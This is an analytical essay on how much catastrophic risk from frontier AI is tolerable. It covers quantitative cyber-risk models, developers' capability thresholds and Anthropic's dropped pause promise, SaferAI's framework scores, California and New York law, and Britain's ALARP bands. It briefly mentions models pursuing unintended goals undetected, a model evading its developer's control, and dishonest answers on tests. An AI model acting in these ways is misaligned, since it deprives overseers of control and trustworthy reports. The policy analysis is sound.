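Researchers began to build similar calculations for AI in 2025, mostly for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports 16 experts' estimates of how much a model that could solve a given hacking exercise would help a criminal group develop and deploy malware. The experts thought that the models of the time might raise the group's likelihood of success by 5 to 10 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises could help much more.

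Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went much further and modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each one they estimated four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They represented each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity has a range of possible values, with arrows showing which quantities influence which others. The network starts with the hardest benchmark task that an AI model can complete, which influences quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance that each step of the attack succeeds. A computer then draws a value for every quantity, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

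Most of the inputs are judgments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows nuclear power in using structured questioning of experts where data are missing. Murray and colleagues applied this method, approaching 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence, then discussed the results and answered again. This took so long that the researchers covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

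The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases and reduced it in the other two. The reduction may be partly real, since unreliable tools can hinder an expert attacker, but the researchers also attributed it to the simulated experts, whose ranges were too narrow and left out the worst outcomes. In the ransomware case, which had both human and simulated estimates, the humans estimated an increase in risk that was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans also made strange errors. One estimated a quantity with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

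Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see which quantity they disagree about, which is difficult when one calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "serious". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, partly because analysts can update them when new evidence arrives, which they would need to do often. The models of late 2025 completed a little over half of the Cybench tasks. By July 2026 the best models completed about 93 percent, and other researchers had stopped using the benchmark because it could no longer tell models apart.

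*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cybercriminals would do an extra $67.9 billion of damage each year if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. That model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts.

They chose most of the inputs themselves, as placeholders for better data. The calculation also uses an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion per year without AI, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result is proportional to this figure, so this uncertainty alone means it could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The calculation leaves out the help AI gives defenders.

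Even so, the estimated extra damage from public access exceeds $1 billion in every case. Anterola and colleagues use that figure for comparison because it appears in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Even if defensive AI completely canceled the harm from phishing and other common crimes, which make up 73 percent of the total, the remainder would be about $18 billion, or nearly $4 billion with the lowest estimate of cybercrime. The model is much less informative about access for approved customers only, where the estimated damage is below or above $1 billion depending on the inputs.

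The comparison is loose because California's figure refers to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small frauds. A regulator could use the model to set a limit on the yearly cost of cybercrime, but would learn little from it about the chance of a catastrophe, such as one attack shutting down a country's power grid.

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and found too little evidence to produce a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. An AI model may help a lot with the stages that depend on information and much less with those that depend on laboratory skill, so the overall chance of success can stay low. But an attacker often has several ways to complete a stage, and an analyst who considered only one would understate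 the risk. For example, if there are three independent ways to obtain a pathogen and each has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later stages, which could matter most.

They made no estimate of the harm from AI that automates AI research, which could make a loss of control more likely. For this risk, they propose watching for sudden increases in the rate of progress. So the calculations are most developed for crimes that happen every day and missing for extinction, where the demand for a strict limit is strongest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, repeats an earlier finding that the main obstacle is fragmentation, with separate groups working on benchmarks, structured arguments for safety and partial numerical studies.

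### If the probability can't be estimated

One objection is that a limit is useless if nobody can tell whether a developer has exceeded it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, an essay on an OECD website, warns against the analogy with nuclear power and aviation for this reason. An airliner has known parts and a fixed purpose, and its successor is usually similar. A new AI model can have abilities that its developers didn't plan, and criminals will look for uses that no one has thought of.

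One reply is that safety engineers rarely need an exact figure. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), engineers use uncertain probabilities to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins and qualitative judgment. For public access to a Mythos-level model, for example, a tenfold error in the main input didn't change the answer.

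This reply works only when the estimate is far from the limit. Suppose a developer thinks that a model's yearly risk of contributing to mass death is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The limit falls inside that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether the model meets it, and someone has to decide what to do in the meantime. A regulator could require the top of the range to be below the limit. Uncertainty would then count against release, and the developer would have a reason to pay for better evidence. But the developer could instead hire experts who give narrower ranges. The Reactor Safety Study understated its uncertainty, as far as anyone knows unintentionally. An independent body would therefore have to make the estimate or at least check it, as Feynman did with NASA's.

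The risk of extinction is even harder to estimate, because there are no smaller extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and experts' guesses differ by many orders of magnitude. A numerical limit can still support a general judgment that the danger is far too high, as in Russell's argument, but it can't help anyone choose between two designs that both look fairly safe.

### If a number makes deaths legitimate

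Supporters of Vision Zero object that targets above zero sound like permission, and the same objection applies to a risk tolerance. British regulators faced it over nuclear power. In its account of how much nuclear risk is tolerable, HSE recalled that many experts had opposed putting any numbers on the risk. Some thought the figures were too uncertain and too hard for people to understand. Others said that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that a public discussion would provoke objections to things that didn't really bother them.

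HSE published its figures anyway, because it thought people ought to have an accurate account of the risks they live with. It also separated "tolerable" from "acceptable". To tolerate a risk is to live with it for some benefit, while expecting those responsible to keep it under review and reduce it further where they reasonably can. On this view, an operator has to stop if the risk reaches the tolerance limit, but the limit doesn't entitle anyone to let the risk rise that far.

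The distinction is sound, but a company under commercial pressure may ignore it. Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as a "budget" that developers may divide among capabilities, with a larger share for coding, for example, if that is what they want to sell. A company that thinks of risk this way has little reason to reduce it further once it is below the limit. This is the main weakness of a tolerance on its own, and providing that reason is the main strength of a zero aim.

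### When a calculation recommends a high risk

Another worry about numerical limits is that an honest calculation might support taking a risk most people would find appalling. The economist Charles Jones gives an example in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, AI raises people's consumption by 10 percent per year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. Society decides how many years, T, to use AI before shutting it off and keeping the gains.

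Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. If the benefit of extra consumption follows a logarithm, so that each doubling is worth as much as the last, then the value of being alive after T years is 6 + 0.1T. The chance of surviving that long is e<sup>−0.01T</sup>. The product of the two is largest when

6 + 0.1T = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

which gives T = 40. Society should use AI for 40 years, become about 55 times richer, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction.

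The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2 percent rather than 1 percent, the right-hand side falls to 5 and society should never start. If people gain less from each further increase in wealth, as many economists believe, the acceptable risk falls sharply. With one standard alternative to the logarithm, society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones also considers AI that cures diseases, which raises the acceptable risk again because people who refuse the gamble would still die from other causes.

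Because the formula uses a logarithm, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of happiness, however rich people already are. If safety researchers halved the yearly risk to 0.5 percent, the best choice under the formula would be to run AI for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. Few people would accept that recommendation. The model's answer depends heavily on how much extra happiness people who are already thousands of times richer than today would get from becoming richer still, which nobody knows.

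The model also leaves out the option of getting the same growth later at a lower risk, which is what most supporters of a pause have in mind. But criticizing the model's assumptions isn't enough to dismiss the objection, since a regulator who sets a tolerance by weighing costs against benefits will have to make some of them.

But regulators can set a limit without such a calculation. Aviation authorities started from the accident rate of existing aircraft and asked designers to do no worse. Russell starts from the risk that people accept from nuclear power. Such limits don't rise with the promised benefits, so a company can't argue for a higher risk of extinction by forecasting faster growth. They may also block a risk worth taking, but that is better than allowing a risk that is too high when the harm would fall on billions of people who have not agreed to it and who might get the benefits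 more safely by waiting.

### The limit that nobody states

The main reply to all these objections is that a developer has a risk tolerance whether or not it states one. Capability thresholds imply a tolerance, and Campos and colleagues observe that the choice of safeguards does too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one leading developer zero on whether it stated its tolerance in numbers, but that company had still accepted whatever risk its models carried. When a developer declines to state a number, the people exposed to the risk are no safer, and they cannot object that the number is too high.

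A stated number can be wrong and still reassure people who would otherwise have asked questions. NASA's managers underestimated the Shuttle's risk by a factor of about 1,500. But because they had given a figure, Feynman could expose their overconfidence in one sentence by pointing out that it implied a Shuttle could launch every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. If they had said only that the Shuttle was safe enough to fly, he would have had much more trouble showing how far their view was from their own engineers'.

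## The case for capability thresholds and judgment

Because the probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate, most developers have based their rules on capabilities, which they can test, and left the rest to informed judgment. The governments that have legislated so far have done much the same. Murray and colleagues got widely differing estimates even for ransomware, a common crime with many known victims, and nobody has such a record for AI-assisted pandemics. On this view, a company that based its decisions on such estimates would still be relying on judgment, and the calculation would only make that harder to see.

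Thresholds are also easier to act on. A security team can follow a rule that certain protections must be in place before a model with a certain ability goes on sale. If the instruction is to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, somebody must first work out what the team should do.

### From a threat to a release decision

A framework starts with threat scenarios, which describe how someone could cause a catastrophe with a model's help. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network and carries out the whole attack by itself. xAI breaks down the process of making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps and looks for the steps where a model's help would matter most.

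The company then identifies the ability a model would need for the scenario to become much more likely, and makes that ability the capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

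Next, staff test the model, starting with quick tests of knowledge. If the model does badly, they can argue that it is well short of the threshold. If it does well, they need slower evidence, such as trials in a real laboratory. They also have to try hard to get the model's best performance, because criminals will do the same. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer.

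If the model has reached the threshold, or nobody can rule that out, the company adds the safeguards attached to that threshold. For Anthropic's biological threshold, these include classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

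Finally, the developer decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide based on a written report and then inform the board. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide after an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse their decision.

The conclusions are usually in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states in its headings that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 percent would put the chance of unnoticed misalignment that safeguards fail to contain at 2 percent. A reader who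 takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000, and also takes "somewhat likely" to mean 60 percent, would put it at 0.04 percent. The report gives further reasons for thinking the risk is low, but these two readers could agree with every heading and still have estimates that differ by a factor of 50.

### What the numbers in the frameworks measure

Four of the leading developers do use numbers in their frameworks. In the table, Anthropic's numbers come from the version in effect since July 2026, and the other companies' come from versions they published in 2025.

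| Developer | Numerical criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress at twice the rate expected without much help from AI | Speed of research |
| OpenAI | A generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Speed of research |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severity of harm |
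| Google DeepMind | Security levels defined by RAND, a research institute | Protection against theft of the model |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Severity of harm |
| xAI | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests in tests | Reliability of refusals |

None of these is a probability of catastrophe. xAI's limit on forbidden answers comes closest to a risk tolerance, because it sets how often a safeguard may fail. But the danger also depends on how many people ask and what they do with the answers. At a failure rate of 1 in 20, a million forbidden requests would produce 50,000 answers. xAI also set a lenient standard for honesty, requiring a model to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test.

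The frameworks also differ in what happens when safeguards fall short. OpenAI has two main levels, High and Critical, and commits to halting further development at the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Google DeepMind ties each threshold to a security level and explains why that level is needed, but it declines to set criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, saying its thresholds there are still exploratory.

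### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, assesses the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. Researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". At least one colleague then checked the scores for consistency.

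Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and xAI 16, and the median was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22 percent, because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. OpenAI scored 16 percent and xAI 13. No company expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none described a process for deciding how much risk to accept, such as consulting the public.

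The method partly explains these low scores. The criteria come from a framework that Campos, Papadatos and colleagues had proposed earlier the same year, which starts from a risk tolerance, so a company that rejects numerical tolerances on principle was bound to do badly. Campos and Papadatos also worked on the assessment. The researchers scored what companies had written, so a careless company would outscore a careful one if it had written a more thorough document.

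Other results are harder for defenders of thresholds to dismiss. If the great advantage of capabilities is that they can be measured, a framework ought to specify which measurement counts. Yet eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on quantifying their thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None showed convincingly that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

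### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to need safeguards that the company couldn't yet provide. The framework described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. The company hoped to define them once it understood later models better.

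The promise always had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

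Anthropic also loosened other rules. In 2024, after finishing one round of testing three days late, it raised the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six and stopped specifying its tests in advance. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters.

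Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests in biology, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the US government had also shifted its priorities to competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that later models might need were also more than any company could put in place alone. RAND considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

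The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Another reason, reported by Williams and Freund, is that a company has a motive not to admit reaching a threshold that can force it to stop.

The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is much more demanding. It includes making strong arguments that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following the list alone. The company also added a roadmap of public but nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Version 3.1, in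 April, made explicit that Anthropic may still choose to pause, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. In November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk would get the same reaction. They came to see the new version more favorably because they had never thought a pause very likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

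Other critics are less forgiving. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the abandoned promise as one of their reasons. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

### The threshold Anthropic has met

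On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told securities regulators that it had met one of the thresholds in its new policy, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The threshold concerns the automation of AI research, which could make every other danger arrive faster. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and did not claim that any current model had met the threshold.

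One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' worth of gains:

9<sup>2</sup> = 81

Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic had already revised the definition twice since February, and it concedes in the notes to version 3.4 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

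METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures, against a threshold of 2. In the example above, an acceleration of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Outsiders can't determine whether the models had crossed it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

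This is a serious problem for the argument that capabilities are easy to measure. Testers can check whether a model solves a hacking exercise, but they have much more trouble measuring the abilities that matter most for a catastrophe, such as helping a novice through months of laboratory work or speeding up a whole field of research. People still know far more about these abilities than about the probability of extinction, but the easy cases make that advantage look larger than it is.

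Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its plans include ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior and outside review of its risk reports. Protection against theft by state hackers appears only on the list for the industry.

### What the broken promise shows

The promise to pause changed what Anthropic did while the safeguards were affordable. To meet level 3, the company built increasingly accurate classifiers for biological and chemical weapons, which it found it could run at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy to remove the promise before it reached the levels that it expected to be very costly or impossible to meet alone, so nobody has seen what it would have done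 if the policy had required a pause.

One case can't show that every such promise will fail, and it can't show whether competition was the real reason or a convenient one. Any developer can argue that it must keep going because its rivals are less careful. They can't all be right, and if they all act on the argument, nobody pauses. But the problem Anthropic describes is real. A company that stops alone gives up its whole business, and most of the risk remains if its rivals carry on.

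Developers have a better record so far on smaller promises. Anthropic's roadmap set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, so this shows only that a company can keep a demanding promise that doesn't threaten its position.

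Part of the old promise remains, with conditions. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it undertakes to delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It similarly commits to matching its competitors if all those with such models can make that argument. In a close race, neither condition is likely to hold. A company might keep an absolute commitment if it were sure its rivals were bound by the same one, but it would probably need a government to assure it of that.

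### When the baseline moves

The argument from competition depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, a company that withholds its own prevents very little harm. This reasoning is sound for a single release but fails when every company uses it. If ten companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing one leaves nine, so each company can truthfully say its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the ten together are responsible for all the harm.

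The baseline can also drift upward. Imagine that the best tools on the market give a novice a 1 percent chance of making a working biological weapon, and that each new model may raise this chance by up to a tenth of its current value. After 20 releases that all comply, the chance is

1% × 1.1<sup>20</sup> ≈ 6.7%

Several frameworks leave room for developers to take competitors into account. OpenAI's lets it judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do, as did the version of Anthropic's that SaferAI assessed. Meta promises to stop development only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not cover a model that merely matched a rival's.

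A fixed baseline prevents the drift. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with what people could do if they had only the best AI of 2023, and OpenAI compares the speed of research with its speed in 2024. Under such a rule, the twentieth model in the example would be judged on the whole increase from 1 percent.

But Anthropic can use marginal risk to justify going ahead after a model has crossed a threshold. If it believes that the risk from the whole industry is high and proceeds partly because of its competitors, it has to publish its reasoning and describe what it did to alert the public and governments. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. These rules would help people notice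 that the total risk was rising, but they set no level at which Anthropic would have to stop.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly taken over the developers' approach. No major AI law asks for zero risk or sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a limit. For each systemic risk, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, a developer that signs the code must normally define measurable tiers based on capabilities and explain which are acceptable. The developer must allow a safety margin and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but can do so in words such as "moderate". The code therefore requires a reasoned judgment, which the developer may support with numbers. Signing is voluntary, but companies that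 don't sign must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

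- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could easily find in sources other than large AI models. So a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model would have given it too.

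SB 53 sets numbers for how bad an incident must be, but not for how likely it may be. Large developers have to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The law doesn't require the framework to be strict, so it too relies on the developer's judgment. Lansing (2026) calls it far weaker than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Anthropic opposed and California's governor vetoed in 2024, in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. A violation can cost up to $1 million, a trivial sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so it isn't clear that breaking a promise in its better-known policy would break the law.

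The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought it close to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and like SB 53 it will require developers to publish a framework rather than meet a particular level of safety. Even the original version would have left regulators and courts to decide how much risk was unreasonable, possibly after the harm had occurred.

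## The case for combining a zero aim with numerical limits

A company can hold both a zero aim and a numerical limit because it uses them for different decisions. It uses the limit to decide whether it may operate at all. Under the zero aim, it keeps reducing a risk that is already within the limit for as long as harm remains possible.

Radiation experts have worked this way since the 1950s. During the Second World War, the radiologist Robert Stone was responsible for setting tolerable doses for workers on the Manhattan Project. He reported that nobody knew of a safe dose and proposed keeping exposure as low as practically possible. Researchers later linked radiation to leukemia and could find no dose above zero at which the risk disappeared. So in 1958 the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended maximum doses and also asked employers to keep every dose as low as practicable,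 since workers below the maximum were still in some danger.

### Where zero sits among safety principles

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has classified the rules that safety professionals work by. One large family concerns how much safety to aim for, and most of it falls into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Decision they guide |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement principles | Zero aims, continuous improvement, best available technology, "as low as reasonably achievable" | Whether to reduce a risk further |
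| Acceptance principles | Risk limits, exposure limits, equipment rules | Whether a risk is low enough to allow |
| Weighing principles | Cost-benefit analysis, cost-effectiveness analysis | Whether a safety measure is worth its cost |

Another family, error tolerance principles, limits the damage when something goes wrong, as designers assume it will. Early steam engines, for example, had a second safety valve that the operator couldn't reach. Hansson also describes a family of principles for acting on uncertain evidence, which would include a rule that developers must prove a system safe before they build it.

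People who follow any of the improvement principles try to make a system safer whenever they can, but each principle has a different starting point. People with a zero aim start from the harm they want to end. People who practice continuous improvement, which Japanese manufacturers made famous and hospitals later adopted, start from the current system and make many small changes, treating each one as a reason to look for the next. Under the best available technology principle, a regulator requires every company to match the best method anyone has, so the standard rises when somebody invents a better one.

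The best available method may still not be good enough. The frontier developers' best practices combined earned only 54 percent in SaferAI's assessment. Companies can also weaken the best-available principle by arguing that "available" means affordable. Some environmental regulators have accepted this argument, so engineers now describe certain expensive technologies as better than the best available. Hansson thinks a zero aim is harder to reinterpret.

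Hansson criticizes the use of risk limits alone, because a small risk can still be unjustified. Suppose someone hides a bomb that has a 1 in a billion chance of killing one unsuspecting person. The risk is below any usual limit, but nobody should have to bear it, since the bomb does no good.

A limit can also leave people with less protection than they could easily have had. In 1987 American regulators limited benzene, which causes cancer, to 1 part per million in workplace air. They considered a stricter limit too expensive for the petrochemical, coke and coal industries. But only 2.2 percent of the workers exposed to benzene had jobs in those industries. The other 97.8 percent, about 230,000 people, got weaker protection than their industries could have afforded. An employer that also aimed for zero would have had a reason to go below the limit.

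### What a bare zero leaves out

Edvardsson and Hansson write that a goal can be precise about its direction (fewer road deaths), its extent (no road deaths) and its date (5 percent fewer each year from 2020 to 2030). Vision Zero has a clear direction and extent but no date.

Vision Zero was also imprecise about who had to do what. Sweden's parliament adopted it unanimously, but conflicts emerged when officials tried to make the road system's designers legally responsible, partly because nobody was sure who the designers were. An aim of zero AI catastrophes has the same problem. Developers, cloud companies, regulators and the firms that build products on a model could all support it, and each could expect the others to act. British safety law avoids this by making whoever creates a risk legally responsible for controlling it, as HSE explains.

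Interim targets add the deadline that a zero aim lacks. Sweden's targets for 2020 were 220 road deaths and no more than 4,100 serious injuries. It recorded 223 deaths in 2019, close to the target with a year left. The government has since set a target of halving road deaths by 2030.

There is some evidence that numerical targets help. The researcher Rune Elvik compared Norway's counties in the 1980s and found the best road safety results in those with highly ambitious numerical targets. This doesn't show that the targets caused the improvement, because a county that takes safety seriously is more likely both to set an ambitious target and to fix its roads.

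Governments sometimes have good reason to change a target. The Dutch government tightened its road targets after deaths fell unusually fast. But Elvik warns that if officials keep adjusting a target to match recent accidents, they end up adopting the current number of accidents as the goal.

Austroads' *Zero Pathway Development*, guidance from the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, sets out a fuller method. Planners first describe the road system they want by 2050, with speeds, barriers and vehicles that should prevent all deaths. They test this design against real crashes to see who would still have died. New Zealand planners who examined every road death this way estimated that their designs could prevent 87 percent of them by 2050, so they need further ideas for the rest. Planners then work backward to set interim targets, such as one for 2030, and decide who must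 act if progress is too slow.

AI developers could borrow the design test by asking which catastrophes could still happen if every safeguard they plan worked as intended. If many could, the developers are not on a path to zero, even if they meet every date on their roadmaps.

### The British model

Britain has the best-known system that combines a limit with a duty to keep improving. HSE extended it from nuclear power to other industries, though not always with the same numbers. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, give the usual boundaries for one person's risk of death:

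| Risk of death per year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) |
| Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more |

The upper limit expresses a principle of equity. As HSE describes it, everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable "whatever the benefits". In practice the limit is slightly less strict. In *Looking Beyond ALARP*, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz (2004) jokes that operators should "hardly ever" exceed it, and training material from Britain's Ministry of Defence (2019) allows a dangerous activity to continue for "exceptional reasons".

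In the middle band, the operator has to weigh each possible safety measure against the money, time or trouble it would take. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the 1949 court judgment behind this test, under which an operator may refuse a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between these burdens and the risk. Nobody has defined "gross", but *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also from HSE, suggests looking at what operators did in comparable circumstances.

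Here is an example with invented figures. A chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 100 people, and new equipment would halve that chance for 20 years. The expected number of deaths prevented is

100 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = 0.1

In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so this benefit is worth about £100,000. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the plant could refuse to pay £150,000 for the equipment. Under ALARP it would almost certainly have to pay, because £150,000 isn't grossly more than £100,000. It could probably refuse if the equipment cost £10 million.

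In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it had no plans to change the principles of the three bands.

Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, often see companies misuse the limits. Some confuse the risk to one person with the risk to a group, a mistake that would be disastrous in setting limits for AI. If a system had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing everyone, each person's annual risk would be 1 in 100,000, well inside the middle band for the public. But with 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000 per year. A government that borrowed the British limits for AI would therefore need a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

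### Where supporters of zero would disagree with it

People who aim for zero can accept the upper limit and most of what happens in the middle band, where operators must keep looking for improvements. They disagree with the British model when an operator shows that a measure would cost too much. The operator has then met its legal duty, at least for now, but under a zero aim it would still have an unsolved problem and a reason to look for a cheaper solution.

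They disagree more sharply about the lowest band. In 1981 two leading radiation experts, Bo Lindell and Dan Beninson, argued that no fixed dose is too small to worry about. They wrote that if an employer can reduce even a tiny dose cheaply, the reduction is by definition reasonable.

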